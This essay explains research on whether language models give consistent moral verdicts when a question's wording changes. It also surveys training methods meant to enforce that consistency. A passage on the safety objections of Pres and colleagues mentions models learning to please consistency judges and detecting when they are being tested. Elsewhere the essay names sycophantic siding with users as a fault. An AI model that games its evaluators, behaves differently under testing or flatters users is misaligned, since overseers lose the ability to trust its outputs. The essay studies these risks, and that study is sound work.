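# Training language models to give the same moral answer however the question is worded, and what that consistency shows

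## Moral answers that change with the wording

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for moral advice. The advice can change with the wording of the question, even when the facts stay the same. Developers can train much of this variation away. It is harder to tell whether the model then has sounder values or only more consistent answers, and that depends partly on what kind of variation it was.

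Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models a case about a repairman who cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from a permanent disability. He has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a one-line proposal about what he should do. The study kept the case the same but varied the wording of the proposal, testing each wording 30 times per model. Eight of the models were American commercial systems from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 families. They agreed with "He should rob the store" 40 percent of the time, but disagreed with "He should not rob the store" 98 percent of the time. They opposed the robbery again when the proposal said he should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store, agreeing every time.

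Those figures overstate the swing. Two human annotators read 198 of the responses, drawn from all 14 dilemmas in the study. The agree-or-disagree measure had counted 102 of these as supporting the act, but the annotators found that 39 of the 102 did not, mostly because the model's written reasons argued against the act it had just approved. By the annotators' labels, support was 34 percent for the "should" sentences and 26 percent for the plain "should not" sentences. Elkins and Chun still think the instability is real, and it may well be large in individual dilemmas. But a good part of the jump from 40 to 98 percent seems to come from the model mishandling negative sentences rather than changing its moral conclusion.

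### Verdicts, framings and the missing answer key

The *verdict* is the moral conclusion a model gives on a case, such as "permissible" or "wrong", not the explanation that comes with it. A *framing* is a way of presenting the case that is meant to leave its facts unchanged. Framings can differ in wording, the order of the options, emphasis, or who tells the story. A *paraphrase* is the narrowest kind of reframing, in which only the words change and the emphasis, order and point of view stay the same. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the framing changes. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may give different verdicts on the same prompt. The flip rate therefore has to be compared with the rate at which this happens, which researchers call the *noise floor*.

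The way developers build these models is probably part of the cause. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches them to predict text. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out that a chatty first-person story and a formal third-person report may contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training text. In *post-training*, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This doesn't necessarily make its moral answers more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the earlier versions were more consistent. The fine-tuned versions were less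 consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, and so were the human participants.

If a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same arithmetic problem, at least one is wrong, and an answer key shows which. Moral questions often have no answer key. Thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia, or about how much one owes a difficult parent, and a company that wrote its own list of correct verdicts would be grading the model on agreement with the company. Anyone can check consistency without taking sides, which makes it an attractive substitute. If a model condemns an act in one wording and approves of it in another, something has gone wrong whichever verdict one prefers.

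Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *SaGE*, when GPT-4 was a leading model. They took 10,000 moral questions, generated five paraphrases of each, collected answers from 11 models, and reduced every answer to the rule of thumb it seemed to follow. They then scored each model on how similar those rules were across paraphrases, with higher scores meaning more consistency. The best model scored 0.681, which they took as a sign that even the strongest systems were inconsistent. They also applied the score to two ordinary benchmarks that do have answer keys, where a model's accuracy did not track its consistency.

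### How far the verdicts move

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the fullest figures here on everyday quarrels. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5, all since superseded) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a background sentence, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often when the models judged the same unedited post again, at rates from 4 to 13 percent depending on the model. Retelling the story in a neutral first-person or third-person voice flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts.

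That last number should be discounted somewhat because the retold versions changed the task slightly as well as the narrator. They came with their own instructions and answer labels, such as "main person at fault" instead of the forum's slang. Changing the task alone also changed many answers. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed about 23 percent of the answers, and so did moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt. When the model was given no instructions and just replied to the post, 55 percent changed, though another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and human readers agreed only moderately with its readings.

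In one of their cases, changing a single sentence reversed the majority verdict. A man questions his girlfriend's choice of a caffeinated tea because caffeine has often set off her anxiety. His post ends by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", expecting it to help him, but three of the four models then blamed him. Such flips matter to the person asking because, across all the rewrites, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was blamed.

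Newer models look much steadier in Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged ten pairs of paraphrases with its step-by-step reasoning mode on, and again with it off or at its minimum. In both modes, every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both paraphrases in at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur had expected frequent flips and rejects that hypothesis. With only ten pairs, though, each consistency rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points. The models were less consistent when the people in a case changed. Madur wrote ten cases in three versions each, varying details such as nationality, religion or age, and the verdict differed between versions in one to three of the ten cases, depending on model and mode.

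Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on yes-or-no questions about 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model with a settled view that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". Huang independently varied the question, the printed order of the answers and the labels on them to separate their effects on the reply. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias unrelated to the dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly favored the word "no", whichever question was asked. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed unbiased when only the question was reversed, but once Huang balanced words, labels and positions, it showed a marked preference for affirming whatever the question proposed.

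Huang also had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 different ways, to measure its view without a yes-or-no question. The ratings stayed fairly steady. The yes-or-no answers mostly agreed with each other when the ratings clearly favored one course, but split when the ratings were near the midpoint. Decisions the models wrote in their own words matched the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. Some of the instability in forced-choice tests therefore comes from the answer format, and other methods can get a steadier verdict from the same model.

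*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes what happens by default as well as the wording. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's decision, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the other the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second. Eight mostly small or older models gave this double "no" in 6 to 55 percent of 218 scenarios. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose hard scenarios, keeping only those on which simulated adherents of five moral theories had disagreed. On a random sample from the full pool, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from about 30 to about 17 percent. The model with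 the fewest double "no" answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was not necessarily the most consistent, because it said "yes" to both questions 23 percent of the time.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report the most alarming figure, a contradiction rate of 78 percent. For each of four scenarios and three ethical frameworks, they wrote three prompts that evoke the framework without naming it. The frameworks were deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences; and virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the person acting. They translated the answers of three small models into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. The 78 percent, or seven pairs out of nine, is an average over the three models for one scenario under one framework. In that scenario, someone tells a dying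 mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. The study's tables add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18 percent, and several combinations produced none.

Even the 18 percent figure does not measure how often a model's answer flips. One of the dementia prompts asks whether the lie is morally correct and another asks whether telling the truth would be, so a model could answer yes to one and no to the other while holding the same view. In the worked example, neither reply reaches a firm verdict. The replies conflict, after translation into symbols, over what the right answer depends on.

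### Why the studies seem to disagree

Moral verdicts barely changed in one of these studies and were close to arbitrary in another. Much of this conflict is explained by differences in what each study changed.

| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 7.5% of verdicts flipped, about the noise floor |
| Words only | Madur | No more than one flip in ten pairs |
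| Narrator's voice, with new answer labels | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 24.3% flipped |
| Instructions around the case | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | About 23% to 55% flipped |
| "Should" to "should not" | Elkins and Chun | Apparent support for robbery rose from 40% to 98% in US commercial models |
| "Approve" to "oppose", answer order, labels | Huang | At least one bias in every configuration |
| What happens if the agent does nothing | Lee and colleagues | "No" to both versions in 6% to 55% of cases |
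| The consideration stressed, sometimes the act in question | Nokhiz and colleagues | 0% to 78% of answer pairs in conflict |

Surface changes to the text have little effect. Changes to the narrator, the form of the answer or the structure of the choice have larger effects, but it is also less obvious that the verdict should stay the same after them. Nobody has a reason to judge a quarrel differently because it rained, but a person who thinks that killing is worse than letting die might have a reason to treat the two deer cases differently.

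How often verdicts flip also depends on how hard the cases are. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 9 percent of the time, while verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54 percent of the time. In 2024, Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, but less consistent on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving. Madur's five models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios in the full test, many of them textbook cases like the runaway trolley. Most of the scenarios were therefore probably far from the point where any model would change its verdict, and a low flip rate on such easy cases is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

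### What could happen when training removes the variation

Suppose a developer trains a model until its flip rate on moral cases falls to zero, for instance by rewarding it for giving the same answer to every wording of a question. There are at least three things that could explain this result.

The model may now give *better-founded verdicts*, which are stable because they depend on the morally relevant features of the case. Its verdict about the repairman would then depend on facts such as the harm to the store's owner, how serious the daughter's condition is, and whether there was another way to pay. The verdict would stay the same if the question used "should not" instead of "should", but it could change if one of those facts changed.

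Training may instead have produced *fixed verdicts*, answers that stay the same across wordings but depend no more on the relevant features than they did before. Such a model answers that the repairman did wrong however the question is worded, and it might give the same answer even if the owner had told him to take the money.

The remaining possibility is *suppressed variation*, in which sensitivity to framing no longer shows in the tested answers but persists inside the model or returns in other conditions. For example, the model might answer one-line proposals consistently but change its answer when the repairman tells the story himself over a long conversation. Suppressed variation can coexist with a fixed verdict, and one model may have well-founded answers about promises but merely fixed ones about euthanasia. The flip rate does not distinguish these outcomes, because it is zero on the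 tested prompts in all of them.

None of this requires deciding first whether there are moral truths. "Better-founded" describes what a verdict depends on, which an experimenter can examine by changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the answer changes. Someone who believes in objective moral facts and someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes can run the same experiment. Even if they disagree about the repairman, they can agree that his daughter's diagnosis should affect the answer and that the printed order of "yes" and "no" should not. They may dispute what else should affect it, such as the difference between acting and standing by, but they can do that without first agreeing on what he should do.

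## Which changes of wording should leave a moral answer unchanged

A developer who trains for consistency has to decide which prompts should get the same answer. Let x be a prompt, f(x) the model's answer, and g a change to the prompt, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The answer is *invariant* under g when f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning that the changed prompt gets the same answer as the original. Other changes should alter the answer in a way the developer can specify in advance. If g′ is the matching change to the answer, the requirement becomes f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), which is called *equivariance*. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a wide range of training goals in these two forms.

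Negation requires equivariance. In the repairman case, g inserts "not" into "He should rob the store", and g′ swaps "agree" and "disagree". Elkins and Chun write the coherence requirement as p₀ + p₁ = 1, where p₀ is the rate at which a model agrees with the "should" sentence and p₁ is the rate at which it agrees with the "should not" sentence. For the American commercial models on the robbery case, the sum was 0.40 + 0.02, or 0.42. Over all 14 dilemmas, the same models averaged within 0.08 of 1. Four small open-weight models agreed with each sentence a little under a quarter of the time, so their sum fell short of 1 by 0.54.

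The sum is a fairly weak test. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass it, and when results are averaged, a shortfall on one dilemma can cancel an excess on another. A consistent model could also produce a shortfall, because "should" and "should not" are not exact opposites, and someone who thinks an act is optional rejects both. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but their annotators found only one response in 198 that judged the act permissible but not required, so this explanation seldom applies to the models they tested.

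### Deciding what counts as the same case

Neither formula specifies which changes should leave the verdict unchanged. The choice is easy when only the weather in the question changes, but for many other changes it is a moral judgment. Whoever builds the training set makes that judgment on behalf of everyone who will use the model.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made edits that were meant to keep a quarrel the same. One kind of edit added a sentence about the other party, such as "They've done this kind of thing before". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. But many people would blame a repeat offender more than a first offender, and for them the added sentence is a relevant fact.

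The same difficulty arises with features that psychologists have studied. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several that shift people's judgments of what is permissible, including how close the people involved are to each other and how directly the agent acts. A strict utilitarian would want a model to ignore closeness, because a stranger's pain is as bad as a cousin's. Most other people think they owe more to their cousins than to strangers. A developer who trains a model to give the same verdict for both has taken the utilitarian's side, even if the training code rewards only consistency.

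Sometimes people agree enough about which changes are morally irrelevant for a consistency test to be informative. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of cases, with and without noise such as irrelevant details, emotional distractors or an unrelated earlier conversation. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but generally not what the list covered. The paper presents this as evidence that the models track moral structure and not surface form. That seems fair for unrelated conversation but is less clear for emotional material, because distress can be a distraction in one case and a reason to help in another, and someone has to decide which before the test begins. Listing the right features is also a different task from reaching a verdict on them.

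### One dilemma in six versions

An invented case shows where the disagreements start. Dana promised her father that she would never move him into a care home. He now has dementia and has twice left the gas on overnight. A good home nearby has a room available. Is it permissible for Dana to move him there? (A) Yes. (B) No.

| Change | New wording | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Dana "gave her father her word" | Stay the same |
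| Swapped options | (A) No. (B) Yes. | Stay the same, so the letter changes |
| Negation | "Is it impermissible for Dana to move him there?" | Stay the same, so "yes" becomes "no" or the reverse |
| Different narrator | The father tells the story | Disputed |
| Emphasis on one value | The case opens with two sentences on what a promise to a parent is worth | Disputed |
| One changed fact | "Last month, on a clear day, he told her to do whatever was safest" | Free to change, but only toward "permissible" |

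Hardly anyone would object to the first row, but real paraphrases seldom match so closely in meaning. "Put him in a home" sounds more disapproving than "move him into a home", and in some countries a nursing home offers more medical care than a care home. Swapping the options clearly should not change the moral answer. Negating the question should not change it here either, because an act is either permissible or impermissible. Pairing "Should Dana move him?" with "Should Dana leave him where he is?" would be less reliable, since a person who thinks both courses are acceptable could say no to both questions.

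A change of narrator is a harder case because it can give the reader new information. If Dana's father can give a clear account of the promise, his illness and the gas, he probably still understands enough to have a say in where he lives, and this bears on whether Dana may overrule him. When Dana tells the story, the reader hears only her side, and a careful adviser might want to hear her father's before judging. If a verdict concerns only the act, it should not depend on who describes it, but a developer could reasonably demand the same verdict from both versions only after making sure that the new narrator reveals nothing new.

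The father's remark changes the facts in a way that should shift the model's answer towards permitting the move, but it doesn't determine the answer. If the model had said that moving him was wrong, it might now say that it is permissible, and if it had already said that, it should say so again, perhaps with more confidence. People disagree even about this, because some doubt that a man with dementia can release his daughter from a promise she made to him when he was well.

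The version that emphasizes promises adds no facts and contains nothing false. Whether it should be allowed to change the verdict depends on how one resolves a long dispute about human framing effects.

### Whether a framing effect is always an error

On the standard view, which comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. This principle is called *description invariance*, and Tversky and Kahneman held that people who violate it are being irrational. In 1981 they asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The two pairs of options have the same outcomes, but people tended to take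 the certain option when the wording was about saving and the gamble when it was about dying.

They also believed that people who gave inconsistent answers wished they had not. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that the evidence for this was anecdotal. In two experiments from 1993, 69 percent and 47 percent of people who had shown the effect said that both versions deserved the same treatment. In a newer experiment, McKenzie and colleagues found that about 20 percent of participants switched between the two versions of the disease problem. Those who switched rated switching as more reasonable than the others did, and reading arguments for and against description invariance had almost no effect. The experiment covers only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question, and McKenzie and colleagues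 mention other research with rather different results.

Kahneman later proposed that the decision maker, rather than the theorist, should judge whether two versions differ enough to justify different choices, so it matters what people think of their own inconsistency. This proposal is hard to apply to a chatbot because the user usually sees one version, the model answers one prompt at a time, and the developer who compares the versions will not have to live with Dana's decision.

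#### Wording as information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect can be rational even when the framings are logically equivalent. Speakers do not choose their words at random, so listeners can learn from the choice as well as from the literal content. Two framings are *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. In one of their experiments, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then had to place one of the cups at the edge of the table. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full than those asked for "a half-full cup". Similarly, a doctor who reports that 85 percent of patients survive, rather than that 15 percent die, may be hinting that the treatment compares well with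 others, and a patient has good reason to take the hint.

If this account is right, people who already have the missing information should be harder to sway, and in at least one case they are. Saying that a basketball player "made 40 percent" of his shots usually makes him sound better than saying that he "missed 60 percent". The wording mattered much less to people who knew the game well, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. The same people were swayed as much as anyone else by the wording of a medical result.

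The information leakage account does not explain everything, however. In the disease problem, both programs in a pair get the same kind of wording, so it is hard to see how the word "saved" could hint in favor of one of them. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established what information leaks there. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people, varying how informative the speaker's wording could be. Framing effects shrank reliably when the speaker was competing with the listener, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording, even though words that nobody chose should carry no hint. This suggests that something besides information leakage contributes to framing effects.

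#### Choices without a best option

McKenzie and colleagues also defend choices that change with the description in cases that leakage does not explain. They argue that people's values are often too vague or too conflicted to rank every pair of options. Their example of conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If neither option outranks the other, choosing differently under two descriptions need not involve a wrong choice. The standard view counts at least one of the two choices as bad because it assumes that one option is best for the person choosing. The student's conflict also differs from an exact tie, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie but would not resolve the conflict.

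This applies to Dana's case and to the difficult cases where models' verdicts flip most. If the reasons do not rank her options, an adviser who says "permissible" on Monday and "wrong" on Tuesday may not have ranked them wrongly, but neither answer admits that the question was open. Elkins and Chun note that two users with the same facts may get opposite advice, each given with full confidence. Incomplete values might excuse the difference, but they don't excuse the confidence. McKenzie and colleagues also accept a limit here, since two choices can each be defensible alone and still combine into a plainly worse result.

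The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and defends some framing effects even in people who know that both descriptions fit the same act. In one of his examples, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter before the Greek fleet can sail. He prefers obeying the goddess to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description draws attention to real reasons, and that when those reasons conflict, it can be rational to value the act differently under each description. His argument drew 27 published commentaries, which he answered in *Frames and rationality* (2022).

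In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) finds Bermúdez's case original but unconvincing. He objects that Bermúdez says too little about whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments show nothing about framing, let alone rationality. McKenzie and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they want a separate argument for each effect that anyone defends this way. Bermúdez himself does not use his argument to defend the usual answers to the disease problem.

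Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks that he should have. The word "saved" suggests that the 600 would otherwise die and that a program rescues some of them, while "die" suggests that the program itself does harm. Many moral theories distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Żuradzki adds that the gamble treats everyone alike, since all live or all die. His data give the proposal only mixed support. Participants did not rate the programs differently on whether they would harm or kill many people. The 164 people who rated fairness did rate the gambles as fairer, but they gave the "saved" version of the gamble a higher score than the "die" version, which has identical outcomes. Fairness also favors the gamble under both wordings, so it cannot by itself explain why people reject it under one of them.

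#### From people to models

Bermúdez's defense fits a person who has both descriptions in mind at once. A model that condemns Dana when the prompt emphasizes promises may never have considered the description that emphasizes the gas. Noticing that a case has two sides is a reason to weigh both, and it doesn't justify a verdict that depends on which side the prompt stresses. So for the emphasis version, the standard view gives the better rule in most cases. The exception is cases that are truly open, where the model should consistently answer that they are open.

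The leakage account allows answers to vary more with wording, but it also shows where they should not. A patient does well to take a hint from a doctor's wording because the doctor knows about other treatments and has no stake in misleading anyone. A user describing a quarrel to a chatbot knows more about the facts than the chatbot does, but is also a party to the quarrel. If the user's wording implies that the other side was unreasonable, a model that takes the hint is sycophantically siding with the user. Participants in the experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues discounted the wording of speakers whose interests opposed their own, and a similar discount seems right when giving moral advice. The wording may show how the user feels, which can properly affect the tone of a reply, but it is weak evidence about who was in the wrong.

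### Ignoring differences that matter

A flip rate counts the cases where a verdict changes when it should not have, but misses those where the verdict should have changed and did not. Machine-learning researchers call the second error *excessive invariance*, and they studied it in image recognition well before anyone trained chatbots to be consistent. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers could ignore changes to the content they were supposed to recognize. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that a common remedy for oversensitivity made excessive invariance worse. Classifiers that had learned to keep their answer under any small change to an image also kept it when a small change made human judges see something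 different.

The same lesson applies to text, where a small edit can greatly change the meaning. Adding "not" to a question changes only one word, and the remark from Dana's father adds one sentence to a story that may be a page long. If a developer treats prompts as equivalent because they share most of their words, training will teach the model to overlook these differences.

Two 2020 papers gave language researchers ways to test for both errors. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to test examples that would usually change the correct answer. The result is a *contrast set*, a group of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. A model that relies on superficial patterns tends to miss the difference. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced a testing method called CheckList.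 Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, and its directional tests make a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding an insult to the end of a tweet about an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. The synonym version of Dana's case is an invariance test, and the version with her father's remark is a directional test.

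Recent moral tests show clear signs of excessive invariance. The small models in Elkins and Chun's study agreed with "should" and "should not" wordings at almost the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no" in Huang's experiment is another example. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* also cites work in which models failed to apply moral rules flexibly in new contexts. The evidence on negation is the easiest to interpret because it depends on logic rather than on a contested view about which facts matter.

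In the extreme case, a model always gives the same reply. If f(x) is "I can't advise on moral questions" for every x, then f(g(x)) = f(x) for every possible change g, and the flip rate is zero. A model that always answers "it depends" does equally well. It even passes the negation test, because someone who thinks it depends whether Dana should move her father also thinks it depends whether she should not. Only changing the facts reveals the problem, because if the father has asked to move, his doctor recommends it and Dana has been released from her promise, hardly anything is left for the answer to depend on. To rule out such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues would combine any reward for consistency with a separate measure of whether each answer is good. Judging whether an answer is good is harder in ethics, where there is often no answer key.

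### When the user's own values are part of the question

Tests for sycophancy usually count any change the model makes to its answer because of the user's opinions as a fault. Pres and colleagues, for instance, formalize this as a requirement that prompts with the same meaning get answers with the same meaning, even when the prompts reveal different user preferences. This requirement is plainly right for factual questions, but whether it is right for a moral question depends on what the user wants to know.

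Suppose Dana writes that keeping faith with her father matters more to her than almost anything, and asks which choice would fit her values. Another woman in the same position asks the same question but writes that she puts safety first. A model should advise them differently, because their values are part of the question. This is equivariance again, where g replaces one set of declared values with another and g′ changes the advice to match.

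If Dana instead asks whether it would be wrong to leave her father alone with a gas stove, her priorities matter less, because an explosion would endanger the neighbors whatever she thinks about promises. Some moral relativists would say that her values, or those of her community, still help settle whether it is wrong, while people who believe in objective moral facts would deny it. Both can accept that the size of the danger doesn't depend on her values. A sensible reply could therefore suggest an automatic gas shut-off and a night carer to the woman who wants to keep her promise, and the free room to the woman who puts safety first, while telling both equally firmly that the father cannot go on living alone with the stove as it is.

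## How models are trained to answer consistently

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally treat each prompt separately. They don't compare answers to different versions of Dana's question, so a model can do well on each version and still contradict itself.

Pres and colleagues would add a score for how the answers relate to each other. One form of their proposal looks for the model that makes this sum as large as possible:

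L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(θ) is the ordinary goal, for instance how probable the model makes the good answers in a set of examples. The x's are a group of related prompts, and the y's are the model's answers to them. The function φ scores the whole group, giving 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Because a model's answers are partly random, E takes the average over the answers it might give. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts next to the ordinary goal, and with λ = 0 only ordinary training is left.

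The meaning of "fit together" depends on the prompts. The developer can define φ to require the same reply to two paraphrases and opposite replies to a question and its negation. Prompts about unrelated cases score 0 whatever the model answers.

### Why agreement needs a second goal

If a model answers "permissible" to two wordings of Dana's question with probabilities p and q, its two answers disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average of φ is minus that number. The best possible average is zero, which occurs when p and q are both 1 or both 0. A model that calls everything permissible therefore scores as well as one that calls everything impermissible, and only L(θ) can distinguish them. Pres and colleagues suggest either training for consistency together with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting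 far from the original model.

On factual questions, L(θ) can include the right answers. On moral questions, it is more likely to include the preferences of human raters, or just closeness to the model's earlier behavior. If it includes only closeness, training tends to break the tie between "permissible" and "wrong" in favor of whichever verdict the model already favored.

Because the formula scores pairs of sampled answers, it also pushes a model to settle on one verdict in hard cases, even when the model's uncertainty has nothing to do with the wording. A model that says "permissible" 70 percent of the time under both wordings is not sensitive to framing, yet two of its answers, one per wording, will disagree 42 percent of the time. The same is true of a model that says "permissible" 90 percent of the time under one wording and 60 percent under the other, so both models get an average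 score of −0.42. Methods that directly compare the probabilities under the two wordings do not have this effect.

### The case for training on agreement

Pres and colleagues argue that some faults show up only when a model's answers are compared. If a model tells Dana that the move is fine, and tells a brother who opposes it that the move is wrong, each reply may look sensible on its own. They doubt that more data will fix this, because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily collect and models are still sycophantic. Checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a correct one, and another language model can do it. They hope that training on some kinds of consistency will improve others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow instructions in general.

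One objection is that this only moves the difficulty, because instead of writing good answers, the developer has to specify which prompts belong together and how their answers should relate. Pres and colleagues accept this but think the new task is easier. Their view is convincing for arithmetic or for a user's irrelevant hint, but less so for Dana's case, where deciding whether a change of narrator should matter is part of the moral question.

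Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency training could make a model rigid on tasks where context should matter, and they leave it to experiments to determine how much. Another practical objection is that researchers have often built symmetries into the design of their models, only to see larger, more general models do better. Pres and colleagues reply that they would constrain a model's behavior without changing its architecture.

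Their conceptual objections concern safety. If people judge whether answers are consistent, a persuasive explanation may pass for a consistent one, and a model may learn to give answers the judges like. A stable internal representation of itself is also a compact way for a model to behave consistently everywhere, and it could help the model detect when someone is testing it. They answer that developers should keep testing for deception, and that a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately would be easier to oversee. This reply has limited force for moral verdicts, because most of the methods below reward matching answers and do nothing to make a model's descriptions of itself more accurate.

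### One label for many wordings

*Paraphrase augmentation* is the simplest method. The developer takes a prompt that already has a good answer, generates several rewordings, and attaches the same answer to all of them. Fine-tuning then minimizes −log p(y | x) for each wording x, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y. This loss is small when the model gives the answer a high probability under every wording.

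The target comes from whoever wrote the original answer. A language model can easily produce rewordings, but each one adds to the computation needed for training, and one that changes the question's meaning teaches the model to ignore a real difference. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, used this kind of augmentation as the first stage of training. In the second stage, their model learned to tell better responses from slightly worse ones, using rewards it generated itself.

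A developer without labels can compute a shared target from the model's own scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with *guard models*, which rate whether a chatbot's reply is safe to show to a user. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos generated paraphrases of each reply, scored them with the model, and combined the scores into one target p̂. They then trained the model to reduce the average distance |pᵢ − p̂| between the paraphrases' scores pᵢ and the target.

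Training toward the mean of the paraphrases' scores gave some of the lowest flip rates, but only by pushing scores upward, until some models rated almost nothing as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on a separate safety test also fell slightly. The researchers preferred a rule that sets a low target when a few paraphrases score unusually high, a high target when a few score unusually low, and otherwise a target a little below the middle. Across six guard models, this rule cut the share of replies with at least one flipped paraphrase by about 58 percent and raised accuracy by about 2.5 percent on average.

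They report that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, but their figures are mixed. In the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models, ratings flipped less often for replies first rated confidently unsafe, but more often for those first rated confidently safe. For Granite, the flip rate among confidently safe replies rose from 18.9 to 26.9 percent.

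A slight bias toward "unsafe" makes sense for a guard model, since letting a dangerous reply through is usually worse than blocking a harmless one. Moral verdicts seldom have a safer answer to lean toward. In Dana's case, for example, leaning toward "wrong" protects the promise but leaves her father with the stove.

### The clean prompt as teacher

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, wanted to stop models from following irrelevant hints. Their method starts with a *clean prompt*, the plain question, and saves the model's own answer and reasoning. It then adds a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, to make what later work calls a *wrapped prompt*. Finally, it fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt, minimizing

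−log p(y_clean | x_wrapped)

summed over the training examples. The target is the model's own clean answer, so nobody has to know whether it is right. The cue pointed to a random option and was therefore sometimes correct. Had it always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. They measured how much more often the model chose a given wrong option when the prompt hinted at it. For the kind of hint used in training, this excess fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on new tasks. For eight other kinds of bias, it fell from 43 to 27 points on average. Fine-tuning on clean prompts alone reduced it to 38 points, so extra training explains less than half of the improvement.

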